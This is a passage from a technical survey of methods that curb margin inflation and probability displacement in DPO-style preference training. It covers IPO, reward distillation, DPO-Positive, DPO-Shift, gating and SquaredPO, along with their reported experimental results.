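If inflated margins make a model's answers worse, training that keeps margins smaller should improve the answers. Methods that limit inflation can therefore test this, though most of them change several things at once. The DPO loss puts no upper limit on a pair's margin, and it stays the same when both answers become less likely by the same factor. A method can fix either of these weaknesses separately.

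### Finite targets for the margin

Label smoothing makes the smallest change to the loss. It treats every label as having a fixed chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong:

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Label smoothing gives each pair the loss it would have if a share $1-\epsilon$ of judges agreed with its label, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With 10% smoothing that margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and the gradient pushes larger margins back down. Memorizing labels doesn't let a model exceed this margin without raising the loss, because the loss for each pair includes both labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels limits margins less, since even a flipped pair has a single label that the model can memorize. That may be why *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* still found margins above 40 with label noise at a rate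 of 0.1.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with $(m-1)^2$, so the best margin $m$ for a pair with one label is 1. If a share $p$ of judges favor the first answer, the average loss is $p(m-1)^2 + (1-p)(m+1)^2$, which is lowest at $m = 2p-1$. The target is 0.6 at 80% agreement, compared with 1.39 in DPO, and 1 at unanimous agreement, compared with infinity in DPO. At a margin of 1, the log-probability gap between the two answers exceeds the reference model's gap by $1/\beta$. In IPO, $\beta$ therefore determines how far a one-sided pair moves the model, which it can't do in DPO because the target is infinite.

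The fixed target has an odd side effect, which Fisch and colleagues demonstrate with three answers. Suppose the data contain the labels that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$. IPO can then set both margins to exactly 1, which puts $y_3$ two units above $y_1$. Adding the label that $y_3$ beats $y_1$ should increase confidence in the ranking, but IPO's target for that margin is also 1, and the best fit to all three labels shrinks it from 2 to 1.33.

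In the Pythia runs on Reddit summaries, IPO over-optimized less than DPO, but its answers still got worse past a certain point. Neither IPO nor label smoothing keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, because both losses depend only on the margin between the two answers' implicit rewards.

### Taking the target from an explicit reward model

A single target for every pair ignores how strongly judges prefer one answer. Fisch and colleagues instead train an explicit reward model on the preference data and use its scores as targets. Their distillation loss for two answers is

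$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $r$ is the explicit reward and $\hat r$ the implicit one. If the reward model scores one answer 0.4 above another, the policy's margin for that pair should be 0.4, and if the difference is 3, the margin should be 3. IPO is the special case where every preferred answer scores 1 and every rejected answer 0. The reward model scores the data once, before the language model's training begins, so the extra cost is modest.

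If the training pairs cover every possible answer, the policy with the lowest distillation loss is also the best policy for the original reinforcement-learning objective, even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a limited set of pairs, the loss still constrains only the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair, so both answers can lose probability together.

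Fisch and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$. Rafailov and colleagues' identity implies that this divergence grows exactly as the average implicit reward of the reference model's answers falls, so the penalty directly resists that fall. In Fisch and colleagues' simplified analysis, adding the penalty to the ordinary DPO loss gives a finite optimum.

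### The experiment with length-biased labels

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries and relabeled every pair with it. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs whose lengths differed by at least 10%. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, choosing pairs so that the longer summary won in 20% of the first set, 30% of the second, and so on up to 80%. They introduced the bias through this selection and left the oracle's labels unchanged.

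They trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set, after supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, IPO and four new methods:

- distillation from one reward model, trained on the same biased set
- the same distillation with the KL penalty
- distillation from an ensemble of five reward models, also with the penalty
- DPO with the penalty and no reward model

The researchers trained each policy for 10,000 updates of 16 pairs, a little over five passes through the data. They picked hyperparameters on validation data, trying seven values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 for DPO. They scored the final summaries with the oracle.

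Every training set produced policies that beat the fine-tuned model. The hardest sets were those where shorter summaries usually won, since the oracle tends to favor longer ones. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, all three distillation methods scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best, and it also scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO.

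Fisch and colleagues trained the ensemble's five members on subsets with different length biases, and the loss let the policy match whichever member it already fitted best. When the training data favored short summaries, that was often a member with the opposite bias. Developers can design such an ensemble only if they already suspect that length is the problem, and in practice they may not.

Distillation from one reward model needs no such knowledge. Its advantage can't come simply from having a finite optimum, because IPO also has a finite target, and DPO with the KL penalty showed no benefit over the distillation methods. Distillation adds a separate target for each pair, from a reward model that combines evidence from all the pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence for explicit rewards but weaker evidence that inflation was what hurt DPO.

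The control experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness data without added bias. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra preferred the ensemble-trained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 65.8% of comparisons, against 65.6% for distillation from a single reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, with the rest tied, while single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2%. If unlimited margins did serious damage by themselves, finite targets should have helped here too. But the best DPO run may have avoided the worst inflation, so the control is weak evidence about badly tuned or very long training.

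### Holding up the preferred answer

Other methods don't limit the margin but aim to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. The simplest adds the supervised fine-tuning loss, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This term's upward push on the preferred answer doesn't weaken as the margin grows, but the rejected answer's log-probability can still fall without limit. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this term prevented the collapse in refusals, though filtering out pairs with similar answers worked better.

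DPO-Positive acts only when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability. It subtracts a penalty from the margin inside $\sigma$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \beta\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer has lost 10 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 30. The margin is 2, so ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty is 5, the quantity inside $\sigma$ drops to −3 and the weight rises to 0.95. Training then strongly favors raising the preferred answer's probability. Once that probability is back at its starting value, the penalty disappears and the margin can again grow without limit.

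Cal-DPO adds squared terms to the loss that pull the preferred answer's implicit reward toward a fixed positive value and the rejected answer's toward a fixed negative one. This limits the margin between the two rewards and prevents them from falling together.

Guo and colleagues object that extra supervised or regression terms, such as those in DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO, may interfere with what the model should learn from the preference data. The objection has some merit, because a preferred answer should sometimes lose probability, for example when a better answer exists outside the pair. Their alternative is PRO, described earlier, which approximates DPO's full regularizer by treating all unlabeled text as one large answer.

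In one version, PRO amounts to DPO with additional comparisons in which each labeled answer ties with this large answer. Models A and B from the earlier table had the same DPO loss, although B almost never gave the preferred answer. In B, the preferred answer has an implicit reward of −0.57 and everything else has 0.09. In A, the rewards are 0.05 and 0.02. Because the gap is wider in B, the tie adds more to B's loss than to A's, and the two losses are no longer equal.

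Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\beta$ at 0.1. Under DPO, answers got much longer during training and the win rate fell. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values, and preferred answers gained probability. With Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, the version of PRO that trains on preference pairs had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4% for DPO. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, where the score rose from 19.2% to 29.0%. On ARC, a set of science questions, this version scored half a point lower than DPO. This is one of the better results for limiting inflation, but PRO fixes both weaknesses of the loss at once, so we can't tell from it which fix mattered.

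### Weakening the downward push

DPO-Shift reduces how much the rejected answer counts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The downward push shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the gradients had lengths 3 and 5 and an inner product of 12. Setting aside changes in the pair's overall weight, one step then has these effects:

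| $f$ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −3 | −13 | 10 |
| 0.95 | −2.4 | −11.75 | 9.35 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −6.75 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | +3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Lowering $f$ helps the preferred answer but slows the growth of the gap. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off occurs in a single step whenever the two answers' gradients align and the squared length of the rejected answer's gradient exceeds their inner product. In a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, the gradients aligned for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and the gap grew more slowly for 82%.

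The loss doesn't change if the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the preferred answer's falls by $f$, so with $f$ at 0.95, the preferred answer can still fall almost as fast as the rejected one. The effect of DPO-Shift varied in practice. At this setting, Llama 3-8B gave the tokens of held-out preferred answers a geometric mean probability of about 22%, compared with 5% after DPO. But when *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested DPO-Shift on a much smaller model, preferred answers lost 10.6 units of log-probability, only slightly less than the 11.9 they lost with DPO.

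The answers themselves improved only slightly. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that a language model scores from 1 to 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO and 6.74 with the best DPO-Shift setting. Only 7 of 16 DPO-Shift settings beat DPO for Llama 3-8B, and only 3 of 16 did for Qwen 2-7B. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge rated how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favors a method designed to keep such answers likely.

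When $f$ was set to 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. With $f$ above 1, lowering the log-probabilities of both answers by the same amount reduces the loss, so training encourages a drop that ordinary DPO only permits. This is direct evidence that pressure to make both answers less likely can ruin a model, though it doesn't show that the smaller drops in ordinary DPO cause similar harm.

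### Gating unlikely answers

*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the downward push only for rejected answers that are already unlikely, where squeezing is worst. It replaces the constant $f$ with a gate that depends on the model's current probabilities. One version uses the geometric mean $s$ of the rejected answer's token probabilities:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 20%, 0.5 when it is 10%, and 0.08 when it is 5%. It never drops below about 0.007, so the rejected answer always has some influence. Training treats $g$ as a constant when calculating gradients, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

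The gate works mainly by changing the balance between the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer's reward is 0, the rejected answer's is −4 and the gate is 0.08. Ordinary DPO would give both pushes a weight of 0.018. With the gate, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is only about 0.3, so the upward push has a weight of 0.42 and the downward push a weight of 0.03. The upward push is more than twenty times as strong as in ordinary DPO, while the downward push is only slightly stronger.

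The paper compares several remedies on Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs of Anthropic's data. The table gives average changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model, including for unrelated answers. The gap is the difference in log-probability before multiplying by $\beta$.

| Method | Gap | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
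| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gating | +8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

IPO and gating widened the gap equally, but unrelated answers lost more than five times as much log-probability under IPO. The size of the gap therefore doesn't determine how much probability other text loses. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's average gap would be a margin of 1.4, an implied preference of 81%. Preferred answers can therefore lose a great deal of probability while the average margin is still moderate.

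Across four models and two datasets, gating always raised the preferred answers' probability. The need for gating varied. In LLaMA-7B, DPO alone lowered preferred answers by only 0.06 on Anthropic's data and raised them by 1.1 on UltraFeedback. Two GPT judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. The paper leaves human judgments, standard benchmarks and safety tests to future work.

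### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. Let $t$ be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence averages $t\log t$ over the reference model's answers, and other divergences average a different function $f(t)$, which is unrelated to DPO-Shift's factor. When the penalty uses $f$, the implicit reward is $\beta f'(t)$, up to a constant that cancels in the loss.

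The function $t\log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. This causes no problem when the penalty covers all possible answers, because their probabilities must sum to 1. But Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all answers or only those in the data. If it covers only those in the data, and some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as any of theirs, the optimal policy cuts the probability of every training answer to about 37% of its original value or less. To avoid this, the function must be lowest at $t = 1$ or above. They prove that this condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

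Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Earlier work had required $f$ to be convex, and this function isn't. The implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r = \beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$$

which falls steeply as an answer becomes less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.01, making the rejected answer 100 times less likely, while the preferred one stays the same, gives a margin of 4.6. DPO would need to change the ratio between the two by a factor of about $10^{200}$ for the same margin. SquaredPO therefore stops pushing after much smaller changes. If the preferred answer falls, its reward also drops steeply and training pushes it back up.

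Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's. They also tested χPO, which uses a different divergence.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the collapse, but its summaries were never much better than those of the model it started from, and DPO stopped after one epoch did at least as well. The experiment shows that limiting movement prevents damage from long training, but not that it helps a run of sensible length. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the one-epoch models were nearly equal, with DPO slightly ahead. The researchers used standard DPO hyperparameters, so tuning might improve SquaredPO.

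Preferred answers lost probability under both methods, but much less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in DPO's first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO.

### Changing the pairs or the order of training

Developers can also limit the damage without changing the loss, for example by training on-policy, on answers the model has just written. Ren and Sutherland expect this to reduce squeezing. Another reason, from Kim and colleagues, is that DPO can move probability unchecked to text outside the pairs. If training proceeds in rounds, with new answers and an updated reference model each time, the model will write some of that text itself, and a judge can reject it.

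On-policy data seem to improve answers without stopping displacement. Tang and colleagues' online models wrote better answers than their offline ones, yet the preferred answers still lost probability. Both results would follow from Kim and colleagues' argument, because new samples don't stop probability from moving but do let a judge correct the model when probability moves to bad text. The correction works only if the new pairs contain a useful contrast, which a pair of refusals lacks.

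Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This slowed the fall in the probability of other text and improved the final answers. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated the procedure on Pythia-410M, unrelated answers lost 20.3 units of log-probability instead of 27.6, but preferred answers lost 12.2, slightly more than with ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning on both answers thus seems to protect other text better than it protects the preferred answer, and the improvement in answers can't depend on keeping the preferred ones likely.

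### What the downward push contributes

The MT-Bench scores for DPO-Shift suggest that it would be a mistake to stop pushing down rejected answers altogether, even if that push causes squeezing. Llama 3-8B scored 5.64 after supervised fine-tuning, 6.51 with DPO, and 6.12 with DPO-Shift at $f = 0.5$, which halves the rejected answer's influence. For Qwen 2-7B the scores were 5.88, 6.88 and 6.15. Halving that influence removed about 45% of DPO's improvement in Llama and 73% in Qwen.

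In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined what each push does over a whole training run. They took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether a small step using only the upward push or only the downward push would make those answers more likely. The test compares two gradients, and its predictions closely matched the actual effect of single steps.

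Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. For Pythia on prompts from the same dataset, the upward push accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which neither model had trained on, the upward push at first moved both models toward their final answers, while the downward push worked against it. Later the downward push moved them toward those answers, and in Pythia the upward push then worked against it.

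Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, which has no such push. This is still a hypothesis. The test shows what moved a model toward its final answers, which need not be good. They also checked whether a push was useless when it worked against the final answers, by removing the downward push early in training or the upward push late. Both changes lowered win rates, so each push seems to limit the other.

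They then built a version of DPO that shifts emphasis from the upward push to the downward push during training. It achieved higher AlpacaEval win rates than DPO in three models, averaged over three runs each. This result seems to conflict with their finding that removing the downward push early is harmful, because their schedule starts with the upward push alone. Whether starting this way is harmful may depend on when the shift happens.

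Wang and colleagues' schedule also does nearly the opposite of gating. Rejected answers become less likely as training goes on, so gating tends to weaken the downward push on them late in a run, while the schedule strengthens it. Both methods reportedly produce better answers than DPO. They could be compatible if the late downward push helps when applied to rejected answers that are still fairly likely and does harm when applied to the rest. Combining the schedule with a gate on the same model and data would test this.

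### What the methods fix and how researchers tested them

The table applies to a pair with a single label.

| Method | Finite best margin | Resists both answers falling together |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, IPO, reward distillation | Yes | No |
| Cal-DPO, PRO | Yes | Yes |
| Added fine-tuning term, DPO-Positive | No | Yes |
| DPO-Shift | No | Weakly when $f$ is near 1 |
| Gating | No | Strongly once the rejected answer is unlikely |
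| SquaredPO | No | In practice, but without a guarantee |

A method can thus keep the margin finite without keeping the preferred answer's probability stable, or the reverse. The evidence that either improves answers comes mostly from win rates and general benchmarks, as it does for DPO-Shift, SquaredPO, gating and Wang and colleagues' schedule. PRO's tests also covered factual accuracy and following precise instructions.

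Distillation clearly helped in the length-bias experiment, which is the most direct test of biased preference data. Other tests of unfamiliar conditions were less demanding. Yang and colleagues tried DPO-Shift on prompts from a second dataset. Pipano and colleagues gave general questions to models trained on summaries, and in that test limiting displacement brought no gain over DPO.

The main evidence on safety is the refusal experiment, which supports the added fine-tuning term and the filtering of similar pairs, neither of which limits the margin. The closest test for calibration is Huang and colleagues' cap on the margin, which cut confident errors by about a third but also limited how far the model could move.
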